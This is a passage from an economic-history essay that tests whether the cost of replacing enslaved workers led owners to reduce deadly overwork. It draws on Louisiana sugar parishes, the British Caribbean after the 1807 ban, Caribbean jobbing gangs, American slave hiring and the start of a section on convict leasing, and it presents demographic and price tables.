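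Hard driving had to produce about 0.8 of a hogshead more per hand, or a fifth of the crop, to cover a loss of 31 dollars. Suppose a planter cut the harvest day from eighteen hours to twelve and frost kept him from extending the season. If people worked equally well at every hour, he would have lost a third of his sugar, worth about 51 dollars per hand. If they worked half as well in the last six hours, he would have lost a fifth, worth about 30 dollars per hand.

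By this estimate, hard driving earned the planter at least roughly what it cost him, and possibly much more. The estimate also attributes every extra death to the long harvest day. If summer heat or diseases new to the arrivals caused some of those deaths, a shorter day would have saved fewer lives, and the planter would have had less reason to allow it. If Tadman overestimated the number of newcomers, there were fewer extra deaths and hard driving was more profitable than estimated. But a planter who could spread the harvest over more workers or more days would have lost less sugar by easing the pace.

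The rise in slave prices probably didn't change this result much, because sugar became more valuable too. Labour became more expensive in the 1850s, but higher sugar prices and productivity widened most planters' profit margins (Schmitz 1977, *Economies of Scale and Farm Size in the Antebellum Sugar Sector*). Tadman's figures imply that sugar output per slave in the thirteen parishes was about a quarter higher than in the 1840s, and suggest that sugar prices rose by between a quarter and a half during the 1850s. Together these would have raised the value of each worker's sugar by about 55 to 85 percent, roughly as much as the price of a field hand rose, and the break-even price would have risen with the value of the sugar.

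Cotton planters paid the same prices for enslaved workers as sugar planters did, but they gained less from an extra hour of work because picked cotton could wait and they had little machinery that could sit idle. Whitten finds that farms in the sugar parishes had $10.85 of implements and machinery per improved acre in 1860, compared with $1.74 in Mississippi. The owner of a steam-powered sugar mill lost money whenever cane arrived too slowly to keep it running. This difference could explain why the same replacement cost protected workers better on cotton plantations, even if the owners were no different in character.

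Relative to what a worker could earn, the Louisiana price was only about a third higher than the Jamaican one. A field hand at 1,143 dollars cost between seven and eight years of hire at 150 dollars a year. In Jamaica in the early 1760s, a man at the 50 pounds assumed earlier cost about five and a half years' hire. We shouldn't expect a difference of that size to end overwork, especially among planters hurrying to harvest before frost.

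Tadman's figures for the 1850s correspond to a natural decrease of about 17 per thousand a year. Jamaica's loss between 1751 and 1775 was about 30 per thousand, or about 20 excluding deaths during seasoning. These figures are rough, and the two places had different diseases and mixes of age and sex. Still, the comparison suggests that Louisiana's lower rate of loss came more from having no captives straight off the slave ships than from the price of its workers.

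### Two sugar plantations where births exceeded deaths

Slave populations grew on some Louisiana sugar plantations. *The William J. Minor Plantations* (Sitterson, 1943) is a study of the diaries and account books of Minor, a wealthy owner who lived near Natchez, Mississippi, and ran his Louisiana estates through overseers and his sons. His records show 148 births and 74 deaths at Southdown between 1850 and 1862. They show 236 births and 131 deaths at Waterloo between 1834 and 1858, even though cholera killed 37 people there in 1851.

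Southdown had 203 slaves in 1850. If Minor neither bought nor sold anyone afterwards, the plantation's birth rate was about 47 per thousand and its death rate about 24, close to the rates for American slaves in general. Including any babies whose births and deaths went unrecorded would raise both rates but not change the surplus of births.

Neither low malaria nor a balanced sex ratio fully explains these results. Southdown was in Terrebonne, one of two sugar parishes outside the high-malaria belt, but Waterloo was inside it. Males made up 57 percent of people over twelve at Southdown, but almost everyone there belonged to a family group, and Minor may have bought fewer single men than his neighbours.

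In his written rules, Minor told overseers to attend to the sick and keep people out of cold, wet weather as much as possible. He also told them, "When the weather is fine push the work." Follett (2005), in *The Sugar Masters*, describes planters who combined this kind of paternalism with a modern capitalist outlook. The rules don't show how overseers behaved, and Minor was often away. Sickness was common, with 86 people on Waterloo's sick list on one day in 1855.

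Minor's estates show that a Louisiana planter could grow sugar on a large scale without a shrinking workforce, but not that his methods were more profitable than his neighbours'. If the gains and costs of hard driving were as close as the estimate above suggests they could be, planters could have made different choices with little effect on their profits. Two estates with one unusually attentive owner also can't outweigh the figures for thirteen parishes.

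### Sugar, slavery and a supply of people to buy

Tadman calls his explanation "monocausal" because he thinks only sugar can account for the contrast between North America and the rest of the Americas. But he argues that sugar produced lasting natural decrease only together with slavery and access to a slave trade. American cotton districts had slavery and a slave trade without sugar, and their slave populations grew. So did the slave population of Minas Gerais, a region of Brazil with little sugar. Jamaica's population grew after emancipation, although it still produced sugar. Barbados had sugar and slavery, but births exceeded deaths once planters stopped relying on captives from Africa.

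The domestic slave trade supplied Louisiana's sugar planters with adults already raised in other states. The planters' losses were too small to exhaust the supply. The 13,459 people missing from the thirteen parishes in the 1850s were less than 2 percent of the natural increase of American slaves in that decade. Replacement was expensive but always possible, and the price depended mainly on a national market in which sugar planters were a small minority.

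This changes the replacement-cost argument, because the same price for a worker may have been above the break-even price on cotton plantations but apparently not in the sugar parishes, at least for many owners. A planter can also work people to death and replace them even while the country's enslaved population is growing fast, as long as other owners will sell to him.

The Louisiana evidence supports Tadman's claims about sugar better than his claim that a slave trade was necessary, because Louisiana planters never lost access to one before the Civil War. For the latter he relies on Barbados, which was unusual in other ways. By 1807 only about 10 percent of its slaves were African-born, and by 1817 it had 84 enslaved males for every 100 females. A population with so many island-born women would have had more births than most even if planters could still have bought people from slave ships.

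## What happened when slave imports were cut off

Louisiana's sugar planters could always buy workers from other states, but planters in the British Caribbean lost their outside supply in 1807. People on both sides of the slave trade debate had predicted what would follow. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson explained in *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves* (1823) why he and his allies had attacked the trade before slavery itself. They expected that masters who could no longer get slaves from Africa would take better care of the ones they had, if only out of self-interest. They thought colonial legislatures would then make good treatment a legal duty, and slaves would gradually gain privileges until freedom was only a small step away.

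The Jamaican planter Edward Long made a similar prediction in a private letter of June 1804, which Morgan transcribed. Long wrote that a ban on slave imports would push planters "most forcibly" to maintain the number of enslaved workers through births and the careful rearing of children. But he doubted that births could replace the workers lost to droughts and epidemics, and he thought estates unable to buy new workers would soon be ruined.

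If the replacement-cost argument is right, then after 1807 owners should have eased the work, improved the food and encouraged births. Some of this should have begun earlier, because the price of captives was already rising.

### What captives cost before the ban

Eltis, Lewis and Richardson (2005), in *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807*, collected the prices of nearly 230,000 captives on arrival in the Americas. Reid (2007), in *Economic Growth in a Slave Plantation Society*, prints their Caribbean averages beside the price of sugar. The last column of this table divides one price by the other. (A hundredweight is about 51 kilograms.)

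| Years | Price of a captive (pounds) | Price after removing inflation (pounds of 1700–01) | Sugar of equal value (hundredweight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1754 | 31 | 36 | 19 |
| 1770–1774 | 43 | 43 | 24 |
| 1780–1784 | 44 | 40 | 18 |
| 1785–1789 | 60 | 56 | 26 |
| 1795–1799 | 61 | 44 | 19 |
| 1805–1807 | 73 | 46 | 30 |

In Reid's table, the price of a captive rose 65 percent between 1780–1784 and 1805–1807, but only about 15 percent after adjusting for inflation. A separate series by McCusker, in *Price of slaves in the Western Hemisphere*, shows a similar unadjusted rise, from 44 pounds in 1775–1783 to 72 pounds in 1793–1807. Measured in sugar, a captive cost about the same in the late 1790s as in the early 1750s, but the price then rose by more than half in ten years.

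Even that rise may not have made workers more expensive relative to their output, which is what matters for the formula. Reid argues that planters paid more for captives because each one produced more. If Burnard is right that sugar output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810, a captive who cost 30 hundredweight of sugar in 1805–1807 repaid that price in about a fifth less working time than one who cost 19 hundredweight in the early 1750s. Greater output per worker could also have raised the gain from hard driving. The price rise before 1807 is therefore a weak test of the argument. The ban is a better test because the British colonies as a whole could no longer legally buy replacements at any price.

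### What owners changed

Jamaican planters began preparing for a ban before it came. In 1797 the island's assembly put a £10 tax on every imported captive over 25, and a later report to the assembly claimed that the slave ships were bringing younger people as a result. Planters also bought more women, and Reid finds assembly debates suggesting they did so to increase births. They bought more people overall while they still could, and traders landed 157,814 Africans in Jamaica between 1791 and 1800, far more than in any other decade of the century.

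Clarkson wrote that after 1807 some planters introduced the plough to lighten the digging, gave women easier treatment before and after childbirth, and offered rewards for rearing infants to a certain age. He acknowledged that a few had done these things earlier. He thought the ban had made some planters "think more" and that good treatment had become more common, though still not as common as it should have been.

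When Clarkson republished the essay, he wrote in the preface that he had since seen new evidence and had overrated the improvement. By then he was campaigning to end slavery itself, and saying that nothing had changed would have helped his campaign. His original claim that treatment was somewhat better is therefore more persuasive than his retraction, although he gave no figures for either.

Clarkson also explained why an owner's good intentions might not reach the field. Some absentee owners sent humane instructions from England, but their overseers and drivers could still whip people as they chose. Clarkson called all the colonies' laws for protecting slaves a dead letter. A witness before the House of Commons had often heard people in Jamaica say that the assembly passed its new slave code "because of the stir in England about the slave trade". In 1788 Grenada passed an act that, according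 to its title, would promote the increase of its slaves. But courts there would not hear a slave's evidence against a white person, so a manager could escape punishment for cruelty if no other white person saw it.

Planters responded to the shortage of workers in a way the abolitionists had not predicted. *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (Higman 1986) estimates how many slaves worked on each crop. Its "new sugar colonies" are those Britain acquired from the 1760s onwards, including Trinidad, Grenada and what became British Guiana. The "marginal" colonies, such as the Bahamas, grew no sugar.

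| Colonies | Slaves, 1810 | Slaves, 1830 | Change | Share in sugar, 1810 | Share in sugar, 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sugar colonies, including Barbados | 156,150 | 150,870 | −3% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Jamaica | 347,000 | 319,000 | −8% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| New sugar colonies | 246,400 | 199,250 | −19% | 54.7% | 70.5% |
| Marginal colonies | 15,800 | 15,480 | −2% | none | none |

The new sugar colonies lost about 47,000 slaves in these twenty years, but the number working in sugar rose from about 135,000 to 140,000. Owners there cut the number in coffee by more than half and the number in cotton by three-quarters. With fewer workers, they favoured sugar, where each worker earned them the most but death rates were also highest. This was a reasonable response to scarce labour, and it probably increased deaths. The simple version of the replacement-cost argument leaves this out because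 it assumes that an owner chooses how hard people work but not which crop they grow.

Women's work did not become lighter overall. Planters reserved most skilled jobs for men, so as the number of men fell, women became a majority in the field gangs of Jamaica and the older colonies. More than 80 percent of women around age thirty in the sugar colonies worked in the field, while the share of men peaked at about 65 percent at age twenty. Women dug cane holes and worked nights in the mill like the men, with what Higman calls "some concessions" for pregnancy and nursing. Estates also had less outside help with the digging, because jobbing gangs declined after the trade ended (Radburn and Roberts 2019, *Gold versus Life*).

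Prices also suggest that owners did not value future children very highly. Around 1820 a man in his prime still sold for 10 to 30 percent more than a woman, even though only women could add to the workforce by bearing children. Owners may have valued childbearing more than these prices show, if men's field work was worth enough to outweigh it. But an owner who expected to depend entirely on births would have had good reason to pay more for a young woman.

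Some owners may have failed to adapt. Gosse argues in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica, 1807-1838* that many Jamaican planters could not accept that the ban required a different kind of management. An essay on the website History in Focus suggests a more calculating motive. It finds that owners demanded as much labour as before and became more anxious to extract it as the future of slavery grew uncertain.

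This second explanation fits the formula. For an owner who can't replace the dead, a yearly chance of losing all his slaves without payment has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the earlier example, hard driving became profitable above 17 percent interest. An owner who faced 5 percent interest and a 12 percent chance each year of uncompensated emancipation would reach the same point. Parliament eventually compensated owners based on slave prices, but in the 1820s owners couldn't be sure it would. A ban on imports gives an owner reason to spare workers only if he expects to own them for a long time.

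### Why birth and death rates can change when treatment doesn't

When slave imports stop, no more captives die during seasoning, the period of adjustment after arrival. The surplus of men shrinks because new arrivals no longer renew it and men die faster than women. Later, the last captives brought by ship reach old age at about the same time.

Suppose an owner treats his slaves the same way before and after imports are cut off. While he is still buying, there are 24 births and 50 deaths a year for every thousand people, and ten of the deaths occur during seasoning. Of the thousand, 750 are aged ten to fifty, but only 300 of those are women, so there are 80 births a year for every thousand women of that age.

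When the purchases stop, deaths fall to 40 per thousand people a year. As the numbers of men and women become equal, every thousand people include 375 women aged ten to fifty, who have 30 children a year. A generation later, 100 more people in every thousand are over fifty. If people over fifty die at 80 per thousand a year instead of 20, that adds six deaths a year, and having 50 fewer women of childbearing age means four fewer births.

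| Per thousand people | Births | Deaths | Natural decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the owner is buying captives | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| After purchases stop and the sexes balance | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| A generation later | 26 | 46 | 20 |

The owners in the example became neither kinder nor harsher. Comparing the first two rows would wrongly suggest that the ban had made them kinder, and comparing the last two that they had become harsher.

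Higman found that the average age of slaves in Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo rose from 25 in 1817 to 30 in 1832. The share over fifty rose from 4.3 to 14.1 percent, while the share under ten fell from 22.3 to 18.7 percent. If we assume yearly death rates of 50 per thousand for children under ten, 20 for people aged ten to fifty and 80 for those over fifty, these changes alone raise the overall death rate from about 29 to about 34 per thousand. The registers show a rise from 30.3 to 34.7. If we instead assume a death rate of 60 for people over fifty, ageing accounts for about 3 points of the rise instead of 5. The death rate in Demerara could therefore have risen without planters treating people any worse in 1832 than in 1817, but there is also no sign that they treated them better.

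Ageing also helps explain why more men than women died, a difference that puzzled contemporaries. *Medical Statistics* (1837), a journal's notice of a paper by Lieutenant A. M. Tulloch, gives a yearly death rate of one in 36 for the slaves of the British West Indies. Among adults, nearly twice as many men as women died. Traders had brought far more men than women, so men were overrepresented among the elderly captives. This may not explain the whole difference, since Higman also finds higher death rates among men.

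Tulloch attributed slave deaths to the climate rather than to how planters treated slaves. He relied on the death rates of Black soldiers, whom army rules protected from such treatment. According to the *Inaugural Dissertation on the Influence of Climate on the Health and Mortality*, about 30 per thousand of these soldiers died each year in Jamaica and 40 in the Windward and Leeward Islands between 1817 and 1831. Lung disease was the most common cause. These rates are very high for men of military age, and they suggest that even a careful owner would have lost many people. But soldiers in that period usually died at higher rates than civilians of the same age, so we can't use their death rates to estimate how many field workers would have died under lighter work.

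### What the ban changed in Jamaica

Jamaica's population counts make it possible to roughly separate seasoning deaths from other losses. Reid lists the slave population at various dates and the number of captives whom planters kept between those dates. Subtracting population growth from the number kept gives the natural decrease, although this figure also includes people who escaped or gained their freedom. The table assumes that a third of captives died in seasoning. The last two rows come from the registers.

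| Years | Captives kept, per thousand people a year | Natural decrease per thousand | Deaths in seasoning | Remaining decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1745–1768 | 49 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 1768–1800 | 40 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| 1800–1807 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 1817–1820 | none | 1 | none | 1 |
| 1829–1832 | none | 5 | none | 5 |

The natural decrease fell from 12 per thousand just before the ban to 1 per thousand a decade after it. Seasoning accounts for about 7 of these 11 points, which leaves about 4 for everything else, including any effort by owners to keep people alive. The balance of the sexes probably explains only a little of the remainder, since Morgan finds that women already made up 40 to 50 percent of the slaves on Jamaican sugar estates in the second half of the eighteenth century.

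Most of the fall in the last column came before 1807, when planters could still buy captives. Owners may have taken more care as the price of captives rose, and J. R. Ward's history of amelioration begins in 1750. But the share of Creoles was also growing, and they were more likely to survive and have children than people weakened by the voyage. The table can't separate these causes. It also conflicts with Burnard's view that planters drove people harder in these decades, unless the harder work mainly raised output and killed few people.

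The population counts are unreliable. They show an increase of 32,416 slaves between 1787 and 1789, when planters kept only 11,823 imported captives. Births can't have made up the difference, so the table leaves out the counts from those years. Higman's estimate of 347,000 slaves in 1810 also suggests that the count of 319,351 for 1807 was too low. If so, the loss just before the ban was probably smaller than the table shows, and the ban changed even less.

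The later evidence is clearer because the registers are more reliable. Between 1817 and 1832 Jamaica's death rate rose as the last captives aged, while the birth rate barely changed. An ageing population should have had fewer births, so the younger women may have been having slightly more children. But if the payments to mothers and midwives had worked as planters hoped, births should have risen noticeably in fifteen years. Morgan blames the low birth rate on poor diet and the harsh routine of sugar work, and the payments changed neither.

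The price of sugar also fell by almost a quarter between 1795–1799 and 1805–1807, which complicates the test. Research by Reid and David Ryden, described in *Kingston and the Memory of Slavery*, found that the price of land in rural Jamaica collapsed between 1800 and 1810. Cheaper sugar lowers the break-even price, which gives planters a reason to ease the pace regardless of what a worker costs to replace. This could explain some of the small improvement after 1807.

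### The other colonies

The slave population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. The decline was fastest in the new sugar colonies. In a comment printed with Higman's paper, the economist Gerald Friedman points out that these included the places where slaves cost the most. This looks like the opposite of what replacement cost predicts, but slaves were expensive there because fertile, half-empty land made each worker very productive. Traders in the American South would have moved people towards such places until prices evened out, but political restrictions on moving slaves between islands largely prevented this in the Caribbean.

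The makeup of each colony's enslaved population also affected the comparison. More than half the slaves in Trinidad and British Guiana were African-born when registration began, compared with over 35 percent in Jamaica and the Windward Islands and 7.1 percent in Barbados. The colonies that had recently bought the most captives also had the most people approaching old age.

The best evidence that mortality fell after the ban comes from Trinidad. The death rate there fell by about a third between 1816–1819 and 1825–1828, even though the population was ageing, as it was in the other new colonies. Seasoning can't explain the fall, since the last legal captives had arrived nearly ten years before the first period. Owners may have learned to keep people alive. But each rate covers only three years, so a single epidemic in the earlier period could explain part of the difference. The birth rate fell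 slightly over the same years.

Barbados was the only major sugar colony where births exceeded deaths. The historians John McCusker and Russell Menard date the change there to about 1810. The ban was too recent to have caused it, because the balance of ages and sexes takes decades to change. Burnard estimates that the yearly loss was still 4.8 percent in 1775, so planters there must have come to rely on births sometime after that, while slave ships were still arriving.

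They had particular reasons to do so. Estates already covered nearly all the usable land in Barbados, which had about 193 slaves per square kilometre, compared with 27 in Jamaica and fewer than one in British Guiana. Planters needed enough workers to maintain their estates but had little new land to clear. They also put children to work very early. More than 40 percent of slaves in Barbados were in the field gangs by age nine and more than 70 percent by fourteen, compared with 5 and 25 percent in Trinidad. Higman suggests that these large gangs of children help explain how planters kept up output while demanding relatively little working time from their strongest adults.

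Child labour also lowered the cost of raising a worker, by about 10 pounds in the earlier calculation if the child's work covered his keep from the age of eight. A Barbadian planter therefore recovered part of his spending years before a planter in Trinidad did. Sparing the adults in this way was economical but harsh, because it meant sending small children to weed cane.

After 1817 the birth rate in Barbados rose from 31.7 to 40.7 per thousand. The age structure was fairly stable, so ageing and seasoning explain little of the rise. Better registration of babies who died within days would have raised recorded deaths as much as recorded births, but the death rate rose by only 2.3 per thousand, so at least 6 or 7 of the 9 additional births per thousand were probably real. Of all the sugar colonies, Barbados came closest to what Clarkson's allies had predicted about births, and it had depended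 least on the slave trade when the ban came.

### The United States before and after 1808

McCusker and Menard find that every plantation region in British America went through a similar sequence. Planters first imported many slaves while deaths exceeded births. Then a Creole majority emerged and the slave population began to grow without imports. Maryland and Virginia reached this point by about 1710, Barbados by about 1810 and Jamaica by about 1840.

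Births therefore exceeded deaths in the Chesapeake about a century before Congress banned imports, while traders were still landing captives there. Captives were also cheap. McCusker gives an average price across the Americas of 31 pounds in 1689–1713 and 28 pounds in 1714–1738, compared with 72 pounds just before the ban. At these prices, slave populations grew on tobacco plantations and shrank on sugar plantations. The formula can account for this, as it can for cotton and sugar in Louisiana, but the difference then comes from the crop rather than the price of workers.

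The ban did not produce a visible jump in growth either. By the census counts, the American slave population grew by 28 percent in the 1790s, when traders were still bringing in some captives, and by 29 percent in the 1810s, when legal imports had ended. Natural increase was slightly higher in the 1810s once we allow for those captives. Population growth slowed to 23.4 percent in the 1850s, even though slave prices were rising steeply.

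The ban may still have affected where and how the population grew. As cotton spread west after 1808, planters on the new land could not fill their estates with young men from the slave ships. They had to buy American-born slaves, about half of them women, who had survived childhood and needed no seasoning after an ocean voyage. If imports had continued, deaths might have exceeded births for decades at first in parts of Alabama and Mississippi, as they did in the Chesapeake in the seventeenth century. Virginia owners who sold young people to the west would also have had to compete with traders bringing people from Africa, and would have earned less from each enslaved child they raised. These effects are plausible, but we can't tell from the national totals how large they were.

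### Brazil and Cuba

Brazil and Cuba imported captives for decades after the British ban. Brazil suppressed the trade in 1850 and 1851. Its 1872 census counted about 1.5 million slaves, and an 1887 register listed about 720,000. In Cuba, where the last slave ships landed in the 1860s, the number of slaves fell from about 370,000 in the 1861 census to about 200,000 in 1877.

We can't read these declines as natural decrease, because both countries were also freeing people. Spain passed a law in 1870, and Brazil in 1871, that ended lifelong slavery for children born to enslaved mothers. With imports cut off, high replacement cost still gave owners reason to keep their existing adults alive, but they now had much less reason to care about babies who would not remain their slaves. The laws therefore removed one effect that a ban on imports should have had, which was to make owners encourage births,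 so the totals after 1870 can't test for it.

### How much of the change fits the prediction

The most direct evidence comes from Jamaica, where nearly half of the British Caribbean's slaves lived. About two-thirds of the improvement there between 1800–1807 and 1817–1820 came from the end of seasoning, which did not require owners to change their behavior. Better treatment can account for at most about a third, and births did not rise over the next fifteen years. Births in Barbados and deaths in Trinidad fit the prediction better, but Demerara does not fit it at all.

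The end of seasoning deaths still supports the replacement-cost argument in one respect, because those deaths resulted from planters' decisions to keep buying people. There is much weaker evidence that owners who could no longer buy captives reduced the workload of the people they already had.

Jamaica's population began to grow only around 1840, after emancipation. By then many of the elderly Africans had died, which would have lowered the death rate even if slavery had continued. But work had also changed. Freed families withdrew women and young children from the cane fields wherever they had another way to live, and Higman describes the field gangs becoming increasingly male. A planter no longer lost property he had paid for when a labourer died, so he had less financial reason to protect workers' lives. But workers could now refuse jobs and hours that he could have forced on them under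 slavery.

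## Hired gangs and leased convicts: who pays when a worker dies

When unfree workers were hired out, one person could set the pace of work while another lost money if a worker died. If the replacement-cost argument is right, whoever set the pace would spare workers only as far as their deaths cost him money.

| Arrangement | Who set the pace | Who lost money if a worker died |
|---|---|---|
| A planter's own gang | The planter or his overseer | The planter |
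| A jobbing gang in the Caribbean | Mostly the gang's owner | The gang's owner |
| A slave hired by the year in the United States | The hirer | The owner, unless he could prove that the hirer was negligent |
| A leased convict in the South after 1865 | The lessee, or someone to whom he sublet | Nobody had paid a purchase price |

### Jobbing gangs

A jobbing gang was a group of enslaved workers whose owner, called a jobber, hired them out to sugar planters, mainly to dig cane holes. Barbadian planters had started planting cane in deep holes in the seventeenth century because the holes held manure and kept the soil from washing away.

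Radburn and Roberts cite estimates that a healthy worker should dig about a hundred holes a day, and calculate that this meant moving eleven tons of soil with a hoe. The planter Bryan Edwards expected only 60 to 80 holes in a ten-hour day on ordinary ground, or roughly seven to nine tons, but twice as many holes on loose soil. On British Caribbean sugar estates, sickness and deaths peaked between October and January, during and just after the main digging season. Free whites had no such peak, so the rains and mosquitoes were probably not the only cause. But whites also had better food and housing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the digging.

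Perhaps one in ten slaves in the British Caribbean belonged to a jobbing gang in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. The best count comes from the Jamaican parish of St James in 1774, where 59 jobbers owned 2,134 of the 14,522 slaves, or 15 percent. The median gang had forty people and the two largest had 120 each.

### Why planters hired them

As slave prices rose, planters hired gangs to spare their own workers. In 1783 the manager of Parham, a large estate in Antigua, wrote that the loss of one good worker would "amount to much more than the Money paid for holing many Acres of Land". This digging cost 4.5 to 8 pounds an acre in the Leeward Islands, so the average price of a new captive in the early 1780s, which was 44 pounds, would have paid for five to ten acres.

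That doesn't prove the hire paid for itself. A jobbing gang cost about twice as much as the same number of slaves hired individually. If the estate's own people did other useful work while the gang dug, the extra cost of sparing them was about half the gang's rate, or 2 to 4 pounds an acre. If a seasoned worker was worth 60 pounds, hiring a gang for 100 acres saved money only if the digging would have killed about four to seven of the estate's own people, a high toll for one task.

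Planters also hired gangs because many of the people an estate needed for the harvest were too weak to dig cane holes. A planter who hired diggers for part of the year could grow more cane than his own strongest workers could plant. Overseers often owned gangs and usually hired them out to the estates they managed, so they profited when those estates needed more digging.

Some managers preferred buying enslaved workers to hiring them. In 1783 Simon Taylor, who managed the Golden Grove estate in Jamaica, planned to buy thirty African women so that he would need hired gangs only for the spring planting.

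Hiring also affects the death records discussed earlier. Mesopotamia spent about 100 pounds a year on jobbers between 1751 and 1777 and 293 pounds a year between 1798 and 1808. At Jamaican rates, that paid for digging roughly 15 acres a year in the first period and 45 in the second. Any deaths this work caused among the hired workers do not appear in Mesopotamia's books. Some of the improvement on sugar estates in these decades may therefore have come from shifting deaths to other owners' gangs. Matthew Lewis, the novelist with two Jamaican estates, admitted that the digging was "hard on the hired negroes" but said it at least relieved his own.

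### A jobber's accounts

Digging the holes for an acre took about 33 people one day. Buying that many people at 30 pounds each cost 990 pounds. Jamaican planters paid 6 to 7 pounds an acre to hire a gang, so at the lower rate the owner recovered the purchase price after 165 acres, not counting food and clothing. In Barbados, where the rate was about 3 pounds, it took 330 acres.

A gang that dug every working day could have finished 165 acres in one seven-month season, but real gangs took longer to pay for themselves. One planter thought a jobber needed three or four years to earn back the price of a gang. James Blaw, a doctor in eastern Jamaica, made about 650 pounds a year from 49 people. John Kelly, the overseer at Golden Grove, made nearly 1,500 pounds from 140, and John Scott made 550 pounds from fifty. These incomes were 11 to 13 pounds per person, equal to about 60 to 75 days of digging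 at 6 pounds an acre.

Henry Coor, the millwright who testified against the slave trade, had hired out gangs himself and estimated that jobbers earned 14 percent a year. Sugar planters averaged between 7 and 13.5 percent. Radburn and Roberts calculate a return of 25 percent for Scott, but they seem to have divided his income by his net worth after debts. His fifty slaves were worth about 3,200 pounds sterling, and his income was 17 percent of that. Yearly upkeep of 4 pounds per person, as in Khan's figures, would reduce the return to 11 percent, and a death rate of 5 percent a year would reduce it further, to 6 percent.

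Jobbers could also make money by selling the survivors. Blaw sold his gang in 1776 for 3,071 pounds, or about 63 pounds a head. More than twenty others had died in the six or seven years he spent assembling it. Even if he had bought all seventy or so people at 43 pounds each, the average price in the early 1770s, he would have spent about 3,000 pounds. The sale therefore recovered roughly what he had paid for everyone, including those who died, and he kept the income from hiring the gang out. Planters paid more for the survivors because they were seasoned and used to the work.

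The double rate for gangs probably included a charge for damage to workers' health, though it also covered the jobber's trouble in organising a gang. At 6 pounds an acre, a jobber received about 3 shillings and 8 pence per worker per day, half of it the premium. Over 65 days of digging a year, the premium came to about 6 pounds per worker. Replacing a worker cost 63 pounds, so the premium would have covered an extra annual death risk of about 9 percentage points.

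A jobber owned the people he drove, so each death cost him what it would have cost a planter. He could still profit from deadly work, because the hire was high enough to cover the loss and the slave ships kept bringing replacements. According to one writer of the time, high sugar prices raised the price of a gang's labour and tempted its owner to overdrive his slaves. This is the effect described earlier, in which the break-even price rises with the value of the output.

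Payment by the acre also gave jobbers a reason to ease the work. They didn't care how well the cane grew, so they could let people dig shallow holes and move on to the next field. Taylor complained in 1784 that a gang had "scratched" the fields at Golden Grove instead of digging proper holes.

### Did jobbing kill more people than plantation work?

William Fitzmaurice, a Jamaican overseer and jobber, told Parliament that he had bought 95 people and sold 52 four years later. Radburn and Roberts treat this, along with Blaw's losses, as evidence of how deadly jobbing was. But newcomers died in large numbers everywhere. If a third of Fitzmaurice's purchases had died within three years and the survivors had then died at 4.5 percent a year, as at Mesopotamia, about 60 would have been left after four years, or about 45 if half had died in the first three years. His 52 falls between the two. Blaw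 lost a little under a third, which is what historians generally expect from seasoning alone.

Jobbers may have made seasoning more dangerous. Wealthy planters often gave newcomers time to rest, but jobbers put them to hard labour almost at once. In 1784 a Jamaican bookkeeper had fourteen newly bought Africans clearing trees and stones within six weeks.

Kelly sold all 140 people in his gang to Golden Grove in about 1774, and only 43 were still alive in 1790. That is an average loss of about 7 percent a year, compared with 4.5 percent for the people on Mesopotamia's 1736 list. Most of Kelly's gang had presumably survived seasoning before the sale, so jobbing may have permanently damaged their health. Or Golden Grove may have been an unusually deadly estate. We can't tell which from the figures for one gang.

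Planters and abolitionists agreed that jobbing gangs had the worst lives. Their members walked up to twenty miles to a job, carried a week's food with them, and had only the weekend to tend their own crops. William Beckford, a planter himself, wrote that "it is amazing what numbers of negroes die" in the hands of jobbers. Enslaved people acted as though they believed this too. One planter had known many who ran away to avoid being sold to a jobber, and in 1830 slaves on a cotton plantation in the Bahamas revolted to stop their owner from turning them into a jobbing gang. They risked severe punishment to avoid jobbing and had nothing to gain from exaggerating its dangers.

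By 1832, only 6 percent of Jamaica's slaves worked in jobbing gangs. Jobbers could no longer buy captives from slave ships, and estates short of workers had bought many of the gangs. The decline fits the claim that jobbing depended on a supply of replacements, but it doesn't show that the remaining jobbers treated people better.

### Slaves hired by the year in the United States

American hire contracts usually gave the hirer control of the work and left most of the risk with the owner. Evans (1962), in *The Economics of American Negro Slavery*, finds that the typical contract ran for a year. The hirer paid for the worker's upkeep and for time lost to sickness. If the slave died or ran away, the hire usually ended that day. If the owner could show that the hirer had been negligent or broken the contract, the hirer usually had to pay the slave's fair value.

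Owners used contracts to try to limit what hirers could do. An 1857 Louisville contract required the hirer to treat the slave "humanely" and provide competent medical help when necessary. Employers who planned to take hired slaves out of the state apparently had to pay more.

But these protections depended on proof. In the late 1850s, a prime male field hand in the Upper South cost about 1,300 dollars and hired out for about 142 dollars a year. Work that raised his annual risk of death by 4 percentage points would have cost his owner an average of 52 dollars a year. If owners won damages for a quarter of these extra deaths, the hirer would expect to pay 13 dollars. The hirer also had little reason to worry about harm to the worker's health that would show only after the contract ended.

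An owner who suspected mistreatment could hire the person out to someone else the next year. Twenty-four slaves from one Mississippi estate worked for at least seven employers between 1843 and 1852. The risk of losing workers gave hirers some reason to protect their reputations, especially railroads that needed hundreds of people every January.

According to Evans, shortly before the Civil War a few firms began to offer life insurance on the slaves they hired. If a firm paid for each death itself, it would have had nearly the same financial reason as an owner to take care of them. If it bought a policy from an insurance company, the owner would have been protected, but the firm would have had that reason only if its premiums rose with the number of deaths.

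There are few figures on how hired slaves fared. Charles Fisher, a railroad contractor in North Carolina, had 400 hired slaves in 1860, and three of them died that year, fewer than a mortality table for slaves aged twenty to forty would predict. The Mobile and Ohio Railroad reported eight workers killed in 1856, all of them white, which might mean that it gave white men the most dangerous jobs. One contractor's good year proves little, but it shows that hiring didn't always lead to heavy losses.

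### Leased convicts

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 but allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime. Over the following years almost every former Confederate state leased convicts to private businesses, which put them to work on railroads, in mines and on plantations. Most of the convicts were Black. The lessee fed, housed and guarded them, and the state usually collected rent.

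In a review of *One Dies, Get Another*, Matthew Mancini's history of convict leasing, Brinkley (1999) treats convicts as workers whom a lessee could replace at no cost. *Convict Leasing in the South*, from *Who Built America?*, similarly argues that a lessee whose convict died simply rented another.

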